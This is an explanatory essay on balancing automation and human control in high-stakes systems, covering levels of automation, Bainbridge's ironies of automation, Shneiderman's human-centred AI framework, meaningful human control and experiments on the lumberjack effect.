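# Balancing automation and human control in high-stakes automated systems

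## What does it mean for a person to control an automated system?

An elevator is a highly automated machine that almost anyone can control. The passenger chooses the floor, and the machine closes the doors, moves the car, stops at the right landing and opens the doors again. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes the signals that keep the passenger informed. The button lights up to show that the request has registered, a display shows the current floor, and a tone sounds on arrival.

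Automation is a machine doing part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Elevators, for example, once had human operators, whose work machines now do. Human control is a person's actual ability to set a system's goals and limits, understand what it is doing, and change or stop it. An elevator passenger has this ability within narrow bounds. She sets the destination, can see whether the car is heading there, and can press another button if she changes her mind. She cannot open the doors between floors because of an interlock, a fixed mechanism that makes a dangerous action impossible while a stated condition holds. Few passengers would give up the interlock to gain more control. Firefighters and moving crews have different needs, so they get override controls.

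Elevators are an easy case because the shaft is closed and predictable, and passengers usually aren't hurt when a car stops because of a fault. Faults are more dangerous in aircraft, hospital wards, power plants and cars on public roads. There, too, machines do much of the work while people remain responsible for the result, but the person in charge may have to notice and correct a fault within seconds.

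### Stages and levels

Dividing a task into stages helps to describe how much of it a machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Caring for a patient with diabetes involves all four. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes (gathering). Software predicts from the readings that the level will be too high in half an hour (analysing). A program calculates how much insulin the patient should get (choosing), and a pump delivers it (carrying out).

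A designer can automate only some of these stages. An ordinary hospital infusion pump, for example, automates only the delivery of a dose, which a doctor still chooses. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A patient with a glucose sensor pricks a finger less often but has to notice when the sensor has come loose.

Within a stage the machine can do more or less. The best-known scale for this comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. It has ten levels, and the insulin dose can illustrate four of them:

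- At level 1 the computer gives no help. The patient works out the dose and injects it.
- At level 5 the computer proposes a dose and delivers it only if the patient approves.
- At level 6 the computer announces a dose and delivers it when a countdown ends, unless the patient vetoes it first.
- At level 10 the computer chooses and delivers the dose without consulting or informing anyone.

At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and may report afterwards. It always reports at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when it is programmed to at level 9.

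Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the patient falls asleep, the system delivers no insulin at level 5 but does deliver it at level 6. When a system waits for a person's decision before it acts, as at level 5, engineers say there is a human in the loop. When it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as at level 6, they say there is a human on the loop.

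Stages and levels together determine the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. One system has a higher degree than another if it covers more stages, or if it leaves less to the person at the stages it covers. Some systems can't be clearly ranked this way, such as a program that does the whole analysis of a scan but leaves the treatment to the doctor, and one that gives a little help with both.

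For cars, the engineering society SAE International defines six levels of automation in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, describes them more plainly in *Levels of Automation*, where the person's part goes from "you drive, you monitor" to "you ride".

| Level | Name in the standard | What the person does |
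|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives, with continuous help for either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drives and monitors, with continuous help for both |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | May leave the driving to the system, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Rides, within limited service areas |
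| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Rides, on all roads and in all conditions |

Waymo's driverless cars operate at Level 4 (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*). The level depends on which feature is switched on, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in town.

These levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, which may differ from what the person is doing. In SAE's example, someone who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* similarly tells motorists that at Levels 0 to 2 they are driving, even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly. A car's level therefore shows whose job it is to catch a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that this person is able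 to catch it, which human control requires.

On both scales, the person's role shrinks as the level rises. On the older scale, the person first chooses the action, then approves it, then may veto it, then is told about it afterwards, and at the top has no role. On the driving scale, the person drives, then supervises, then stands by to take over, and finally rides as a passenger. Because each scale has only one dimension, more automation seems to require less human control. Shneiderman rejects this assumption, which he traces from the ten levels to the driving levels, and argues that good design can increase both at once. The elevator fits the scales badly because it would rank near the top of both even though its passengers decide where it goes.

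### The ironies of automation

Systems in the middle of these scales do most of the work and rely on a person to step in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this duty is very hard and that automation makes it harder. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

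A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. Suppose an operator has to raise a tank from one steady temperature to another. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. Someone who was once experienced but has spent years watching an automatic controller may now do no better than a beginner. When they have to take over, the process is probably misbehaving and requires more skill than usual.

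Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would never have done so.

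Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. Bainbridge described both the job and the worker as "deskilled" and noted the effect on morale. A monitoring job is boring and carries great responsibility, but it gives the worker no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility demands. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

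A skilled operator also needs situation awareness, the researchers' term for knowing what is happening in a system at that moment, what it means and what will probably happen next. Because this takes time to build, operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from a failing machine must act knowing much less about the state of the plant.

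Operators cannot maintain this awareness just by watching closely. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace some of this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants require operators to write down readings at intervals, but this is a weak remedy because people can copy figures without taking them in.

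Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. Even a tireless operator therefore cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But human judgement is a doubtful standard for accepting the computer's decisions if it was not good enough for the task in the first place. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

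When a machine does the routine work and leaves the rare hard cases to a person, the person loses the practice needed to handle them. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it fails less often, which gives the operator even less experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

This problem does not affect every system. Where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown, so that nobody has to take over. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the response also has to be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. The argument is strongest for systems that cannot simply stop and that somebody may have to steady by hand, such as an aircraft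 in flight. To maintain skills like these, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The paper's argument is based on other people's studies, and it reports no experiment of its own, so it does not show how large these effects are. Researchers have since measured them by making automation fail on purpose.

Besides inattention and lost practice, automation bias can cause people to miss a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence in plain view shows that it is wrong. For example, a nurse might give an adult dose because the screen recommends it, even though the patient is plainly a child.

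### Fixed rules and sampled outputs

The computers in Bainbridge's plants followed rules that somebody had written, as much software still does. A deterministic tool is software that follows fixed rules, so the same input and settings always give the same output. Examples include a pocket calculator and a program that multiplies a patient's weight by a prescribed number of milligrams per kilogram. Such a tool can contain a mistake, but it will repeat the mistake every time the same case comes up, so a tester has a fair chance of finding it before anyone relies on the result.

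A generative model is a trained model, such as a large language model, that produces text, code or other content by sampling likely outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and a supervisor has no written rule for predicting them.

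A program can check some of these outputs if it has a specification, an exact statement of what an output must satisfy, such as "a whole number of units between 0 and 10". A request for a kind letter to a worried patient has no such specification, so a person has to read the result.

Developers also use generative models to build AI agents, which carry out many steps and use other software with little human direction. An agent may search files, write a program, run it and send the results to someone. A common safeguard is to put a human in the loop, so that the agent waits for approval before certain actions. This is level 5 on the 1978 scale. As requests for approval accumulate, the reviewer, like Bainbridge's operators, pays less attention, an effect known as approval fatigue.

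### The practical problem

A person can thus have a role in a system, and even the formal power to stop it, without having much control over it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, raises the question of whether a person's mere presence in an automated decision creates accountability or is largely symbolic. Training slides from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the European Union's own institutions, define human oversight as the "active involvement" of at least one person, so presence alone is not enough. A later checklist, EDPS (2026), adds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs and implements it, and that riskier decisions call for more formal and robust arrangements.

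A designer has to decide which stages to give to a machine, whether that machine should be a deterministic tool or a generative model, and where it should wait for a person. The designer also has to keep that person able to correct the machine. To correct it, the person needs to know what the machine is doing and needs recent practice at the task, enough time to act and a working control.

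## Can a system have both high automation and high human control?

A phone camera sets its own focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand. The person holding it still chooses the picture, sees it on the screen before taking it, and can tap the screen to move the focus. Like the elevator, the camera is hard to place on a single scale. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, therefore proposed two scales in 2020, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control the person has. He expanded the framework into a book, *Human-Centered AI*, in 2022.

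### The four quadrants

Dividing each scale into low and high gives four quadrants, which Shneiderman fills mostly with everyday examples.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Elevators, digital cameras |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators |

He wants most complex systems to combine high automation with high human control, especially for tasks like driving, which people understand poorly and where conditions keep changing. He rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly automated but with too little human control, and hopes for cars with plenty of both by 2040. A task can need less human control once its surroundings are standardized, as in an elevator shaft.

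He leaves some tasks to the machine alone, such as inflating an airbag, which has to happen before anyone could decide to do it. Since nobody can step in, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once the product is in wide use. But he doesn't think the need for speed always justifies full autonomy. His 2020 list of these devices included defensive weapons, but in a 2021 essay, *Human-Centered AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that "no weapons systems should be fully autonomous", even where the case for autonomous defence is strong. He was concerned about responsibility, which he called a core value in a military chain of command.

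He leaves other tasks to people because their value lies in doing them. Someone learning the piano may use software for practice or feedback, but a machine that played the piece for them would defeat the purpose.

The chart also has two danger zones. One is excessive automation. His main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manual did not mention an automatic system that could push the nose down. The other is excessive human control, where a design lets people make deadly mistakes. His remedy for that is mostly interlocks. For example, an interlock can keep a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, and a jet's thrust reversers work only when a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. In software, a range check similarly rejects impossible inputs.

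Each of these interlocks deliberately takes control away from someone, and Shneiderman counts that as an improvement. So he wants people to control what they can control well, rather than as much as possible, and that goal is harder to show on a chart.

### Four ways to deliver morphine

Shneiderman works through one product in all four quadrants: the equipment that gives a hospital patient pain relief after an operation.

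- With low automation and low control, a drip bag regularly delivers a fixed amount of morphine.
- With high automation and low control, a machine varies the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. None of these measures how much pain the patient feels.
- With low automation and high control, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. An interlock then blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes, and another limit caps the total over one to four hours.
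- With high automation and high control, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but software uses sensors and machine learning to choose a dose that suits the patient and the disease. The patient can ask why the pump limits the medication. Staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of pumps, respond to power cuts and other failures, and use the records to improve the next model.

Hospitals already use the trigger design, which doctors call patient-controlled analgesia. *Postoperative pain management in patients undergoing posterior spinal fusion*, a review of pain relief after spinal surgery in adolescents, gives the same lockout of 6 to 10 minutes. With a ten-minute lockout, a patient can get at most about six doses an hour, however often they press. The main danger of too much morphine is respiratory depression (breathing that is too slow or shallow). Clinically significant cases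 are rare, according to the review.

The trigger is also safer because a patient who has become very drowsy stops pressing it, but this safeguard fails if a relative presses it for them. As a remedy, some doctors have suggested combining the trigger with the drip by adding a background infusion, a slow, continuous flow of the drug, to the doses the patient requests. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* reports that studies of adults found the infusion increased the risk of respiratory depression. Children seem to be at lower risk, but *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* cites several trials in which the infusion did not improve their pain scores overall, and evidence that it increased opioid use and sedation.

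So giving the pump more of the work did not help when the pump did not respond to the patient's condition. These trials provide little evidence about the sensor-driven design with a control centre, which might do better because it would respond to the patient. Shneiderman proposes that design but cites no trial of it.

The pump's button also works only for some patients. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* calls it unsuitable for people with delirium or dementia, because the patient has to understand the button and press it without help. Even an alert patient can mistake the nurse's bell for the button and get less pain relief than the doctor allowed.

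The combined design may not give the patient more control than the plain trigger. In Shneiderman's description, a patient with the plain trigger controls the dosing, the frequency and the total amount, within limits. In the combined design the software chooses the dose, so the patient decides less, but gets a better-fitting dose and an explanation. The staff in the control centre also gain an overview that nobody had before. Whether human control has increased therefore depends on which people are meant and what they are supposed to control.

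### Supporting control through design and management

Shneiderman calls his list of interface rules the Prometheus Principles. An interface should be consistent, keep the relevant objects and actions in view, and let people act in small, quick, reversible steps. It should also acknowledge every action, show progress and confirm when the job is finished.

A good thermostat follows most of these rules. It displays the room temperature next to the setting, so the resident can see which way to turn the dial. The heating audibly comes on, confirming that the request has registered, and the resident can turn the dial back at any time. The same rules are harder to follow with a morphine pump, because it cannot take back a dose. When an action is irreversible, more of the protection has to come from limits that apply beforehand.

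He also wants support from the organisations around a system. Engineers should build in audit trails, detailed records of what the system did, like those from an aircraft's flight data recorder. Managers should encourage staff to report problems and should review near misses as well as accidents. Outsiders such as regulators, auditors and insurers should check the work independently.

Measures such as logging, testing and review rarely help anyone stop a system in the middle of a mistake, but they give people control over the next version and sometimes a way to undo the damage. When automated trading caused sudden crashes in financial markets, managers could often use good logs to repair the losses afterwards. People control an airbag almost entirely through testing and review.

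All of this takes money and time. In her review of the book, "AI Designed With Humans in Mind" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022), Angelique Taylor, who designs hospital robots, pointed out that the approach needs engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders, and time for such different groups to build working relationships. Many organisations lack the necessary people and time.

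### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about automation and control by trying to define "meaningful human control." Diplomats and campaigners worried about autonomous weapons had begun to demand it without a clear account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They pointed out that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

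In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces may know that she ought to go outside and help someone, yet be unable to do it. She lacks this kind of control because her decision-making doesn't respond to a reason she accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to people acting through machines and derived two conditions for human control.

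One proposed condition for human control, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would have done if the facts or the reasons had been different. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and appeared to do it perfectly, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

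The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one of its designers or users who properly understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when they crash but is still responsible, because the crash traces back to their decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who will rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check in advance that it will let them do their duty. If the pilot could not have found a fault, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors who should have found it.

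Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that highly autonomous systems can and should be under human control. They mean something different by "control" than Shneiderman does, although the claims sound similar. An airbag that inflates in a crash but not when the car hits a pothole could meet both conditions, provided its engineers understand it and take responsibility for it. Shneiderman puts the same airbag under low human control, because the person in the car has no say. An ignition lock with a breath test shows the difference even more clearly, because it responds to lawmakers' reasons and overrides the driver's.

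The philosophical account is useful for identifying who should answer for a system. It doesn't specify whose reasons should count when people disagree, and its proponents accept that a system could meet their conditions while pursuing bad goals. It is also of limited help to a passenger in a car heading for a wall, who needs a way to brake even if responsibility can be traced perfectly to an engineer in another city.

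### Control over goals and control over actions

Much of the disagreement comes from using "control" for two different abilities. Control over goals is the ability to decide what the system should achieve and within what limits, while control over actions is the ability to decide the individual steps.

High automation works well with human control over goals, where a person decides the result and a machine carries out the work. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, describes laser surgery to correct eyesight. The surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye. The lasers then cut a flap and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence, while the surgeon supervises. Some orthopaedic robots mill bone in much the same way, after the surgeon has approved a plan and matched it to the patient's anatomy.

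Giving a person more of any single decision leaves less of it to the machine, even if automation and human control are plotted on separate axes. The surgeon, for example, could not also steer each pulse of the laser without taking that work back from the machine.

One reasonable defence of the stronger claim is that control is an ability, and people can have an ability without using it. Someone who lets a camera choose the focus every time loses no control, because they could still tap the screen to refocus. But this defence works only if the person notices the mistake, knows what to do and has time to do it. A photographer usually meets all three conditions, while a driver whose car swerves may meet none. People can also lose an ability they rarely use, as Bainbridge's operators did with running the plant by hand. High automation and control over actions therefore seem compatible mainly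 when the actions are slow, visible and easy to undo.

Control over goals is also limited, because a person must be able to state the goal in advance. A surgeon can describe the cut in numbers, and an occupant can set a thermostat to 20 degrees. Other goals become clear only during the work. Many writers discover what they want to say by writing it, so a machine that writes the draft also determines part of the goal. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, make the related point that "editing is not writing", using the example of an imaginary typewriter that writes by itself and leaves the author to edit the text.

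When an interviewer raised the trade-off in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman rejected the idea that automation and control are a "zero-sum game". He said designers can automate some tasks heavily and preserve human control "for creative and personal preference tasks", as they do with phone cameras and navigation. In this fairly modest version of his claim, a product has high automation and high human control overall because it contains many tasks and divides them sensibly. That seems right and is useful advice, but it leaves the trade-off in place within each task.

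### Where does a surgical robot belong?

A design belongs in the top right of the chart if automation and human control are both high, but Shneiderman acknowledges that objective measures of control and autonomy still need developing. For now, people place systems on the chart by judgement, and their judgements differ.

With the da Vinci surgical robot, a surgeon sits at a console and moves the controls, and robotic arms reproduce the movements inside the patient. Shneiderman gives surgical robots as an example of automation that increases human control, because they allow more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. Taylor, however, classifies the da Vinci as high control and low automation.

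Medical authors mostly side with Taylor, though they disagree about the da Vinci's exact level. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* places it at level 1 of 5, because the surgeon controls every movement, and reports that 86% of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are at that level. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* uses a different scale and classes this kind of robot as level 0, "no automation". One table in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* lists the da Vinci at level 0 for its approval in 2000 and at level 2 for its first use on tumours at the base of the tongue in 2005.

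People agree that the surgeon has a great deal of control over the da Vinci robot, but they disagree about how much the robot automates. If it automates very little, then it is like a bicycle or a piano, which gives its user a lot of control with little automation, and it isn't evidence that a system can have both. The eye laser is a better example of a system with high automation and high human control.

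Simpler products are also hard to classify. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts a word processor with a spell-checker under low automation and low control, whereas Shneiderman uses spell checking to illustrate design that keeps the user in control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the whole quadrant of high automation and low control as a problem, although Shneiderman puts airbags and pacemakers there. Shneiderman classifies anti-lock brakes inconsistently, listing them with airbags as devices too fast for human control and also among his examples of high automation with high control. Both classifications make sense if goals are separated from actions, because the driver decides to stop and chooses where to steer, while the machine determines when to release and reapply the brakes.

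*Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review by education researchers, tries to make the axes more precise. It bases the degree of automation on how many stages of a decision the software supports and how complex the software is. The number of stages is a sensible measure, but complexity can mislead, since a very simple timer may run a process from start to finish. The review also ties human control closely to a person's sense of agency. That is easier to measure with a questionnaire than actual control is, but the two can differ, since a button that lights up and does nothing might give people a strong sense of agency.

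*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accepts the idea that automation and control can go together but calls the framework "programmatic". This seems fair, because the chart encourages designers to look for something better than a compromise but gives them no way to check whether they have found it.

### Objections from supervision and delegation

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, who study human-computer interaction at the University of Siegen, published one of the more direct criticisms. They read the framework as relying on supervision, which people do badly for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave. Their example is a car that hands back control at the limit of its abilities, leaving the driver a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and carry out the right manoeuvre.

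Shneiderman partly concedes this objection, listing fading skills and the difficulty of staying alert among the open questions in his 2020 paper. The objection is strong for cars and aircraft, where the person's main job may be to catch rare faults, but much weaker for cameras and thermostats, whose users aren't monitoring for faults.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) was friendlier but interpreted the framework in the same way, describing its goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of supervisory control. It noted that several parts of the book end with a "skeptic's corner", where Shneiderman answers likely objections. Its complaints were small, and one was that the book cites too little recent research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. That gap may matter more than the review suggested, because researchers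 in that field have measured how well supervision works.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also see an inherent conflict between giving a person control and having a machine that largely controls itself. They think human-centred models resolve it by simply limiting the machine. They don't think better explanations would help much either, because a system that explained everything as it went along would overwhelm its user. Worse, the user might then be blamed without having had real control. Shneiderman's partial answer, in his 2021 essay, is to give people control panels that let them follow each stage, so that they don't need explanations. This could work well for a mortgage application, but it would not help a driver who has a few seconds to react.

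Pattie Maes, an MIT computer scientist who has debated Shneiderman since 1997, objects that people don't always want control. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl quote her saying that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she would want someone else to do it. Shneiderman argued in the 2021 essay that a home robot that cleared the dinner table would erode an older person's agency, and he suggested a small dishwasher built into or beside the table instead. But someone who finds stacking plates painful might reasonably prefer the robot.

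Delegating a task doesn't have to mean giving up control over its goals, though Maes's point is serious. A car owner can tell the mechanic what is wrong, set a maximum price and refuse extra work. *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), from the programme for the user interface conference UIST, announced a new debate between the two sides for November 2026 and judged that neither had won the old one. Shneiderman's visible, reversible controls are standard on touchscreens, and Maes's software agents survive in recommendation systems and AI assistants.

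Other critics object to the idea that a computer is only a tool. Shneiderman maintains that computers are not teammates or collaborators, because people are responsible for what happens. Taylor thinks this rules out too much, since some robots can do physical things that people cannot. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes AI as "tool + collaborator", provided that people keep the leading role and the final authority. Since Xu and Shneiderman would both leave the decision with a person, the practical gap between them looks small, and much of their remaining disagreement is about wording. Still, the wording may affect how carefully people check a machine's output.

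### Control panels or conversation

Shneiderman returned to this argument in a March 2026 keynote at a conference on how people search for information. He called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed" and asked for interfaces that people can understand, predict and control, according to *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction* (Shah and White, 2026).

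Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, criticised the empty text box. He wrote that most users don't know about ChatGPT's 25 built-in styles and so are unlikely to ask for one. People can recognise an option on a screen more easily than they can think of it unprompted. He proposed that users begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with buttons, menus and sliders for the goal, style, tone and format. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations. Travel and restaurant booking sites already work roughly like this. He would also remove any suggestion that users are dealing with a human-like agent, so that they see the result as their own responsibility.

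Hannah Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab, similarly argued that leaving users of a text box to find a good prompt by trial and error is inefficient and frustrating, and that designers should guide them with suggestions and follow-up questions.

Before the conference, Shneiderman had written to Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He said that only people have goals and intentions. Shah agreed that this describes AI correctly but thought it understated the stakes. He thinks AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, make them less keen to learn, and obscure who is accountable, because people deploy these systems as though they had agency. Shah preferred the term "supertool" and wished he had used it himself.

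Shah's objection is compatible with the control panel and may strengthen the case for it, since a panel looks less like a person than a chat does. But a panel mainly improves control over goals, by helping users say what they want. It does little to show them whether the answer is true. Shneiderman says he believes the design would lead people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he does not report a trial with users. Shah suggested finding out through a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt.

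## Do people cope worse with failures when more is automated?

A driver using a paper map in a strange city has to work out every turn. If she follows spoken directions from a phone, she will probably arrive sooner and make fewer mistakes. But if the phone dies halfway, she may not know which part of the city she is in.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect. The more a task is automated, the more automation helps when it works and hurts when it fails. In a 2021 NASA talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, he compared working automation to a standing tree and a failure to the tree's fall.

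According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), people who take a task back from failed automation can be slower or less accurate than people who had no automated help. Bainbridge predicted a similar effect. The usual explanation is a loss of situation awareness.

### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 earlier experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

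The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the team converted the data to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, starting with manual work at 0 and counting automation of a later stage as a higher degree. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, giving conditions the same rank if their performance did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

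A rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. The version they used, Kendall's tau, compares the conditions two at a time. A pair counts as an agreement if the more automated condition had better performance, and as a disagreement if it had worse performance. The correlation is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It ranges from −1 (complete reversal) to +1 (complete agreement).

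Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people do best with medium, next best with high and worst with low. Of the three pairs of levels, people do better with more automation in two (low to medium and low to high) and worse in one (medium to high). The correlation is (2 − 1) / 3, or about .33.

Onnasch and colleagues calculated this figure for each experiment and averaged the results.

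| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −.242 |

If there were no ties, the correlation of .509 would mean that the more automated condition did better in about three pairs out of four. The correlation of −.337 would mean that it did worse in about two pairs out of three after a breakdown, when people had to do the whole task by hand. The correlations don't show how large the differences were, because a one-second delay and a one-minute delay count the same if both are statistically significant.

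The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The evidence that more automation makes people perform worse after a breakdown is less consistent. Five of the nine experiments found this effect, three found practically no relation, and one found the opposite. More automation reduced situation awareness in five experiments, had no effect on it in four, and improved it in two. The fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

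The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that select an action. For the driver, this is the difference between a screen that shows where she is and a voice that tells her to turn left. The degree of automation had a correlation of .68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

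That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for the boundary. The −.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the other four have no result for performance after a breakdown. The same small group in Berlin ran both, and it included two of the meta-analysis's four authors.

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that good routine performance and a light workload trade off directly against situation awareness and manual skill, and that a division of work between person and machine can serve only one of the two sides. They found no degree of automation low enough to bring the benefits without the losses. They advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a manual takeover would matter a great deal. The advice is sensible, but the claim that a design can serve only one side is too strong. There was a penalty on average,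 but some designs may have none, and several of the nine experiments found none.

A more automated system can be safer overall even if people cope worse with its failures. Suppose one machine fails once in 1,000 hours and its operators recover nine times out of ten, which leaves one unrecovered failure in 10,000 hours. A more automated machine fails once in 10,000 hours but its operators recover only half the time, which leaves one unrecovered failure in 20,000 hours, half the first machine's rate. The lumberjack effect is a reason to prepare for failures. Whether it is also a reason to automate less depends on how often failures happen and how much harm they do.

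### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology thought this made the results a poor guide for places like power plants. They noted that only four of the experiments had used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown, and it had found no effect.

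*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported a test with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole nuclear plant. The data came from a 2002 experiment that was not designed to test the lumberjack effect. Eight crews worked through operating procedures with a computer system that guided them step by step. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures.

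A scenario began with about half an hour of routine tests on the valves that release excess pressure. One valve stuck open. Later, a disturbance such as a leak or a pump failure triggered the pressure relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown later triggered it again. Each time, the crew was supposed to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant.

The crews handled these failures about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change measurably. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

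### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, praised the attempt to study the question outside the laboratory but rejected the conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In 2024, Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, adopted most of Wickens's objections, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied at length.

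One objection, from Wickens and colleagues, was that a valve in the plant had failed while the computer system guiding the crew kept working as designed. They said a proper test would make the guidance itself disappear or recommend a wrong step. They found it unsurprising that better guidance did no harm when something else broke, and thought it might even help.

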